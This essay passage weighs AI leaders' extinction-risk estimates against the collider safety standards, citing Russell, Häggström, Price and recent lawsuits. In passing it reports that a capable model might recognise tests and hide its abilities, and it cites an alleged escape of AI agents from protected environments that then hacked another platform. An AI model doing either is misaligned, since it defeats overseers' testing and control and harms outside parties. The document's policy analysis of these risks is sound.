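Leaders at OpenAI and Google have avoided numbers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, refused to give even a range for the risk in TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), and said that anyone who could give an exact number must be better at statistics than he was. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was equally cautious when she spoke to Royle for *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but was optimistic because he expects humanity to rally as the danger grows, according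 to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

| Speaker and role | Date | Event | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Above 10% | Next decade |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive, Anthropic | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | Not stated |
| Elon Musk, founder, xAI | October 2024 | AI "goes bad" | 10% to 20% | Not stated |
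| Sundar Pichai, chief executive, Google | 2025 | p(doom), not defined further | "Actually pretty high" | Not stated |
| Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer, Google DeepMind | August 2026 | Human extinction | "Not zero"; anything more would be guessing | Not stated |
| Sam Altman, chief executive, OpenAI | July 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | "Very low"; no number | Not stated |

None of these statements includes a condition. Maxwell writes that Hubinger's 10% applies "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger's post does not contain those words.

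Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, considers catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" and any figure a wild guess, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The same article says that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Estimates vary widely with the definition. Freitas Groff (2023) compared advanced AI with several groups of past cases, and the average estimates ran from about 0.03% to 4% for human extinction by 2070 but from 16% to 26% for AI gaining control of the resources that humans now control. Only Hubinger, Ibrahim and Altman were clearly talking about extinction, so Amodei's 25% does not show that he is more worried about extinction than Hubinger.

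People outside the companies have given similar figures. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, puts the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20% within three decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power within 100 years. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for the period up to 2100, but most of them had chosen to work on the problem because it worried them.

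None of the developers presented a figure as their company's official estimate. Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI could kill all humans, but gave the 10% as his own view. Anthropic's safety report of August 2026 assessed the narrower danger that highly capable AI might carry out research on its own and cause catastrophic harm. Maxwell reports that the company judged this risk to be low, with less confidence than before. Both judgments could be right, because Hubinger's figure covers anything AI might do in ten years rather than this one danger.

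### Upper bounds and personal probabilities

The collider figures and the AI figures are different kinds of number. The bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year on the risk from strangelets at RHIC came from an argument based on astronomical evidence, and anyone who accepts the steps of that argument has to accept that the risk is no higher.

Hubinger's 10% is a personal probability, a measure of how strongly he believes something, and there is no derivation that others can repeat to check it. He wrote "above 10%", so the figure is a lower limit. Critics who set 10% against one in a billion are comparing one man's belief with an upper limit based on a body of evidence.

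A fairer comparison uses personal probabilities on both sides. Ord's probability for the LHC was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, though most physicists would have given a far lower number. The figure from Hubinger, who works for one of the companies building AI, is at least 1,000 times the top of Ord's range. The gap is real but much smaller than it looks from the published figures.

### Are the numbers guesswork?

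In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), the software engineer Jake Gold argues that when a head of alignment science says "10%", the public takes it as an expert estimate. But nobody has ever observed AI causing an extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists forecasting COVID could at least study earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and wants people to explain them without "a made-up probability".

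Some of the people who give numbers agree that they are guesses. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". He also told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". The two remarks are compatible if he meant that a guess above 10% is sensible. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* takes the objection further, arguing that governments have to choose which speculative dangers to address and do not worry much about an alien invasion, for example.

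Gold is right that Hubinger's number has no data behind it. But without numbers, readers would be left with words that fit almost any probability. "Not zero" fits both one in a billion and one in two. Altman's "very low" might mean one in a billion, or it might mean 1%, which is thousands of times the limit that Compton reportedly set for the atomic bomb. Readers can at least tell from Hubinger's figure that he thinks the danger is far above any limit that physicists discussed.

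In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball wrote that the real answer to Coxon and Hubinger "is not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He was dismayed that few journalists had asked where the claims came from. Most assumed that the people who make the technology know best, and Ball thinks the industry has encouraged this by presenting itself as a group of geniuses whose work nobody else can understand. He is right that building a system does not make someone an expert on how civilisations end. This is a good reason to give less weight to developers' unsupported claims, but it does not settle whether the danger is real.

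### Do the companies believe their own warnings?

When Hubinger posted, Anthropic was weeks away from a public share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Some people therefore saw his post as "fear marketing", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Investors might pay more for a product that seems powerful enough to end the world. This explanation fits Coxon badly. He said he had resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

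In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that Anthropic's staff had announced that they were building something they believed could kill everyone, and "then declared that they have no interest in stopping". He thinks the danger lies in one narrow kind of system, AI agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He argued that companies could stop developing these agents and lose almost none of their expected revenue.

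Newport thinks the staff's warnings are sincere but mistaken. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he wrote that the more he talked to people connected to the companies, the more he believed that futurist ideas drove their riskiest decisions. He also argued that they cannot build superintelligence, because nobody knows how to and larger language models will not be enough. In his view, the mistake is itself harmful because people who think they are racing to decide humanity's fate will tolerate a lot of damage on the way.

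His claim that they declared no interest in stopping goes too far, because neither Hubinger nor Marks wrote that in the posts he quotes. More than 1,300 AI workers had signed a letter in July asking the American government for measures to slow the most autonomous systems. Altman told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that no gamble with humanity was acceptable, that he would defy his investors if he had to pause, and that he was working on a pact with other companies to slow down. But these are requests and promises, and the companies were still developing more powerful models at the time.

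If developers carry on despite believing in a 10% risk, they can be criticised for inconsistency, but their conduct does not make the risk any smaller. It weakens the estimate only for someone who believed it solely because they trusted the developers.

### How much evidence a warning needs

The philosopher Huw Price, who used to direct Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, defended the warnings in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) against an editorial in *Nature* that had dismissed talk of extinction as fearmongering. He cited a principle of risk management, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He argued that *Nature* lacked the expertise to rule the warnings out, not that they were correct.

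The principle depends on comparing how bad two possible mistakes would be. An emergency room admits many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. A criminal court accepts that some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price concludes that the burden of proof falls unequally when one mistake would be worse than the other. The standard of proof also differs, so a modest case is enough to make a warning of extinction worth investigating, but dismissing one requires a very strong case.

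Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that cold weather could cause the rubber seals to fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, and the engineers' managers overruled them. NASA's management was aiming for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

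This is also his answer to the complaint about guesswork. The *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. People who manage risks often have to use rough probabilities from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. The example supports him only in part. The engineers had designed the seals and could say exactly what would go wrong, whereas Hubinger was talking about systems that do not exist yet and did not say how they would kill anyone.

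Price then considers the Pascal's mugging objection. In the standard version, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic powers to harm an astronomical number of people if you refuse. You think the threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always name enough victims to make the expected harm outweigh the loss of your wallet. A rule that takes every small chance of a huge disaster seriously would let anyone with a wild enough story stop anything. Price calls this a reasonable point and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. He thinks the objection hardly applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny".

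A mugger can invent a high probability as easily as a large number of victims, so a high claimed probability is no protection unless there is some reason to trust it. Price offers expertise as a reason, but experts disagree, and Ball and Gold question whether anyone has expertise on this subject. The principle still justifies studying the risk. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he did not know how worried to be when he agreed to advise a new institute for AI safety. He reasoned that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

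### How much doubt would make 10% acceptable

A calculation shows how little trust in a 10% estimate is needed for the risk to matter. It is this reference's own and uses Ord and colleagues' formula, in which X is the catastrophe and A the statement that the reasoning is sound. Leaving out the risk that remains if the reasoning is unsound can only make the total smaller, so:

P(X) ≥ P(X|A) P(A) = 0.1 × P(A)

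Compton's reported limit was about three in a million. If the risk is 10% when the reasoning is sound, the overall risk can be below that limit only if P(A), the probability that the reasoning is sound, is below 3 in 100,000. Someone who is 99% sure that the reasoning is worthless must still put the risk at 0.1% or more, which is over 300 times Compton's limit.

As Ord and colleagues noted, a small chance of error hardly changes an estimate of 10%. The doubts about AI estimates are much greater than those they had in mind, and could reasonably reduce 10% to 1% or less. To reduce the estimate to three in a million, a person would have to be almost certain that the reasoning behind it is wrong.

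A sceptic can answer that this assumes there is some reasoning to assess. In the original formula, A stands for a published argument that other people can check, but Hubinger's post gives a number without an argument. If a stranger announced a 10% chance that telephones will end the world, nobody would have to grant a 3-in-100,000 chance that the stranger had good grounds. The same applies when an important person gives a number without an argument.

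That answer works against a number given without an argument, but some estimates come with arguments. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the risk into a series of steps, such as AI systems pursuing goals of their own, estimated the probability of each, and multiplied them to get a figure above 10%. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, reviewers who used the same model reached different results. Each probability is still a personal guess rather than evidence, but critics can say which step they reject.

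Freitas Groff's comparison with past cases relies less on intuition about AI. Its estimates of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which cases one chooses and how one combines them. Freitas Groff concluded that the danger is not a case of Pascal's mugging, and that most of the comparisons do not support a probability of doom above one half. The range is too wide to be a good forecast, but even its lowest figure is more than 30 times Compton's limit.

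## Whether AI developers should have to meet the physicists' standard

The argument from the collider reviews to a halt in AI development has four steps:

1. Physicists ran their colliders only after arguing that a catastrophe was practically impossible.
2. AI developers are building ever more powerful systems, although some of them put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more.
3. The stakes are the same, so the standard of proof for AI should be no lower.
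4. AI developers should therefore stop until they have shown that their systems are comparably safe.

The first step is broadly accurate, although nobody had told the physicists how small the risk had to be. The second is true of the developers who have given such figures. The dispute is over whether equal stakes require the same standard, and whether AI developers should stop if they cannot meet it.

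### Who argues for what

AI Impacts compared five projects in which scientists considered whether their own work might end the world: the first atomic bomb, early genetic engineering, RHIC, radio messages to extraterrestrials, and AI. It found proposed limits on the risk of extinction for three of them. The limits for the bomb and RHIC were far below 1%. For AI, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson was willing to accept a risk of up to 2%. The median AI researcher in a survey put the risk higher than that. The comparison gives step 3 some support, but it covers the views of only a handful of people, and AI Impacts did not conclude that developers must stop.

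The philosopher Derek Leben opens *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* with a lawsuit against the LHC and asks how likely the destruction of humanity has to be before it outweighs an activity's benefits. He finds the danger from AI more plausible than the danger from the LHC, yet concludes in favour of building AI.

Others demand proof of safety from AI developers without comparing AI to colliders. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, compares it to nuclear power. He told Whitworth (2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*) that if the acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. That ratio corresponds to a risk of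 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, which is one million to ten million times Russell's limit.

Russell's figures for acceptable risk vary. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports a meltdown limit of one in a million a year and an extinction limit of one in 100 million. In an interview with Handelsblatt (2026), Russell said that the acceptable level for extinction was presumably zero. The choice of limit also affects whether a collider would pass. RHIC's bound from exploding stars, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, would meet a limit of one in 100 million but not one in a billion, and no upper bound above zero could meet a limit of zero.

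In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares the 2023 release of OpenAI's GPT-4 with the Trinity test. In both cases the project went ahead although the people who had studied the danger had not fully ruled it out. Häggström argues that before deploying a model, developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small.

Max Tegmark, who worked on collider risk with Bostrom, also takes the atomic bomb as his model. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he urged companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligence. He calculated it at 90%. His demand puts the burden of proof on the companies but doesn't set a standard they must meet, since a company could calculate a high figure and carry on.

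### Evidence that AI developers do not have

The physicists could calculate an upper bound on the risk by counting natural collisions that had done no harm. AI developers cannot do the same because there are no natural superintelligences to count. Developers rely mainly on testing, and Häggström describes three problems with it. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter. A capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. The people running the tests also have to use the model before they know whether it is safe.

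If developers cannot produce the evidence, requiring it amounts to a ban. Russell replies that other dangerous industries manage safety without the kind of natural evidence that cosmic rays gave physicists. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he said that AI has to become more like aviation and nuclear power, with systems that are safe because of how engineers build them. He believes that safe superintelligence is possible but requires a difficult line of research that the companies are not following.

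Russell also concedes that "safe" is harder to define for AI than for an aircraft, because people can use the same AI system in so many ways. He therefore proposes red lines, things an AI system must never do, such as copying itself without permission or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Red lines would be useful, but even if a system has not crossed any so far, its risk of causing extinction could still be above one in 100 million.

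Even a mathematical proof of safety might not be enough. Suppose the proof has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a serious error, and such an error would carry a 10% chance of extinction. By Ord and colleagues' formula, the remaining risk is at least 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times smaller than 10%, but if it applied to a single year it would be 1,000 times the looser of Russell's limits. The safety of colliders was easier to argue, because a flaw in the argument would not have made a disaster likely. Someone who expects a badly controlled superintelligence to be deadly would expect a flaw in an AI safety argument to make disaster likely.

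The objection is therefore strong against requiring numbers like the physicists', but weaker against putting the burden of proof on developers. Biologists accepted that burden in the 1970s without being able to calculate the risk. Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut, and colleagues persuaded him to wait. In 1974 a committee he chaired asked for a moratorium on some experiments of this kind, and researchers observed it. A conference at Asilomar the next year allowed most of the work to resume under strict rules, but not experiments with highly dangerous organisms or toxic genes.

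Berg later said that the committee had privately expected little or no risk, but that "nobody could say zero risk". The biologists stopped, agreed on precautions and resumed without proving that a catastrophe was practically impossible. This precedent supports a pause more than it supports the physicists' standard. The field was also small and depended on public grants, so the National Institutes of Health could enforce the rules by making them a condition of funding.

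### Whether the benefits justify more risk

Two projects with equal stakes need not meet the same standard if one offers much greater benefits. A delay at RHIC would have postponed discoveries in physics. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a long delay would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented.

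Aaronson's 2% takes such benefits into account. He uses "Faust parameter" to mean the extinction risk that a person would accept, and argues that AI might save humanity from many other dangers. According to AI Impacts, a 2% risk equates to about 160 million expected deaths, far more than any of the physicists' limits would allow. Hubinger's figure is at least five times higher than Aaronson's, and a developer who believes the risk is 10% cannot use Aaronson's limit as a defence.

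At a 10% risk, expected deaths are about 800 million. A pause that removed the risk entirely would be worse than going ahead only if it led to more than 800 million deaths. If it lowered the risk by only one percentage point, the threshold would be 80 million. Counting future generations would favour the pause much more strongly. The benefits objection therefore depends on how much safer a pause would make AI, and the collider cases provide no evidence about that.

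Leben goes further than Aaronson. He argues that humanity might also die out because it failed to build AI, since a superintelligence might be the only thing that could save it from some other threat. He treats extinction as an infinite loss on both sides, so the two risks cancel out, and he decides in favour of AI because of its other benefits, such as an end to poverty and disease.

The two risks cancel out only because Leben treats both losses as infinite. If extinction is a very large but finite loss, the more probable route to it matters more. Leben also compares building AI with never building it, whereas the proposal in step 4 is only a delay. His second catastrophe would count against a ten-year pause only if the pause itself made extinction more likely, for example because a threat that only AI could avert arrived before AI was ready.

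### Future models and accumulated risk

Hubinger's 10% estimate is mainly about future models, so a company could accept it and still argue that its next release is safe enough. Häggström warns against judging each release separately. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one model, it is presumably also acceptable for the next one and for every competitor's model.

If each release has an independent 2% chance of ending the world, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ. That is 50.3% after 34 releases and 49.3% after 35, so extinction becomes more likely than survival at the 35th release. At 10% per release, this happens at the seventh. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of at most about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

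The risks from real releases are not independent. If the danger depends mostly on whether one widely used training method works, each harmless release is some evidence that it does, and the total risk grows more slowly than the formula implies. But a method that controls weaker models may fail on newer, more capable ones.

The collider reviews bounded the total risk from all the collisions planned over a machine's life. A bound for the next collision alone would have been extremely small and of little use. A comparable safety case for AI would have to cover all the models a company intends to build.

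The requirement would also have to start before release. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped from supposedly protected environments inside OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not find out for days.

### Stopping when competitors continue

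Brookhaven could have removed any risk from RHIC by leaving it switched off, but an AI company that stops may make the world hardly any safer, because the others can carry on. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* quotes a podcast interview in which Russell said that investors would fire a chief executive who refused to release another system until researchers had solved the control problem. He added that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both want to stop, but only if everyone else does.

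Häggström accepts that competition helps explain the companies' behaviour but denies that it excuses it. He compares them to players who always cheat in a game that everyone would win by cooperating. He answers the usual worry, that China would overtake American companies that slowed down, by saying that China's leaders are unlikely to be more eager than America's to destroy the world. Compton also thought he was in a race, against Nazi Germany, but by Buck's account he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

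The racing defence also fits badly with Anthropic's reason for existing. Amodei writes that the company set out to create a "race to the top", in which AI developers compete on safety. If Anthropic can influence its competitors to be more careful, it may also be able to influence them to move faster.

Still, the objection is a good reason to address the demand to governments rather than to one company. In September 2026 the companies themselves moved in that direction. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Amodei published a call for slower development and that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed it within nine hours. But Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, or Chinese projects will pull ahead.

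David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposal was a bid to shape regulation in their favour. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, planned share offerings and the White House all put pressure on them not to. A joint slowdown also has legal risks. Tanaka (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact*, reports that four paying subscribers sued the companies, alleging that they had illegally agreed to hold back progress.

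### Who may accept a risk for everyone

Häggström asks readers to imagine a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. The driver has at least asked, whereas Altman, Häggström writes, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, quotes a similar complaint Russell made to the news agency AFP at a summit in New Delhi. Russell, however, blamed governments for letting private companies gamble with everybody's lives.

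The rule that doctors need a patient's informed consent is hard to apply to large projects. Almost nothing that affects many people could go ahead if every person on Earth had a veto, but without one, some people bear a risk that they never agreed to. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. People who want to send messages to extraterrestrials have faced the same problem. In 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a principle that a body broadly representing humanity should decide whether to send them, but the academy never adopted it.

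Like AI developers, the physicists did not ask for the public's consent. They could argue that CERN's member states had approved its work and that there was no real risk to consent to. A developer who believes the risk is 10% cannot make the second argument. But public consent might justify a looser standard than the physicists'. Voters who understood the danger could decide that cures for major diseases were worth a 2% risk, although one country's voters cannot consent for the rest of the world or for people not yet born.

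### Demands for proof or a halt

In October 2025, 800 people, including Russell, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until developers could do so safely. Altman, Amodei and Musk did not sign. Russell told Handelsblatt that the letter was not meant as a demand for a ban. He said developers should go ahead only if they know how to make the technology safe, in a way that convinces the scientific community, and the public broadly accepts it. These conditions put the burden of proof on developers and make scientific agreement the standard, without setting a numerical limit on risk. They also require public acceptance, which neither collider had to obtain.

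In November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued in a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. They wrote that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable (quoted in Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

In court the plaintiffs have to prove their case, as Wagner had to when he sued over RHIC. He faced physicists who denied there was any danger, whereas the AI plaintiffs can quote the companies' own leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and Amodei's 25% estimate. They also cite a warning in Anthropic's share filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

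The quotations are weaker evidence than they look. The plaintiffs write that the companies assign "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of every human being. Amodei's 25% was not specifically about extinction, however, and in July 2026 Altman called the risk of extinction "very low". But the case does not depend only on forecasts. Swenson reports that the plaintiffs also accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems, and that they cite cyberattacks that have already happened. The companies did not immediately respond to her requests for comment.

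### What the companies answer

Amodei gives the fullest answer of any company leader. He argues that it would be wrong not to build AI, because that would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, and reckless to build it too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also writes that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that developing AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster.

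AI developers can make their systems safer, whereas no amount of care at Brookhaven could have changed whether strangelets can destroy a planet. But this difference is also a reason to demand proof from AI developers, because they can do something to meet the demand. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it.

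Amodei's legislative proposals include compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to this. Such evaluators could be more independent than most of the people who wrote the 2008 LHC review. But they would monitor the companies while development continued, whereas the physicists had to make the case for safety before the colliders ran.
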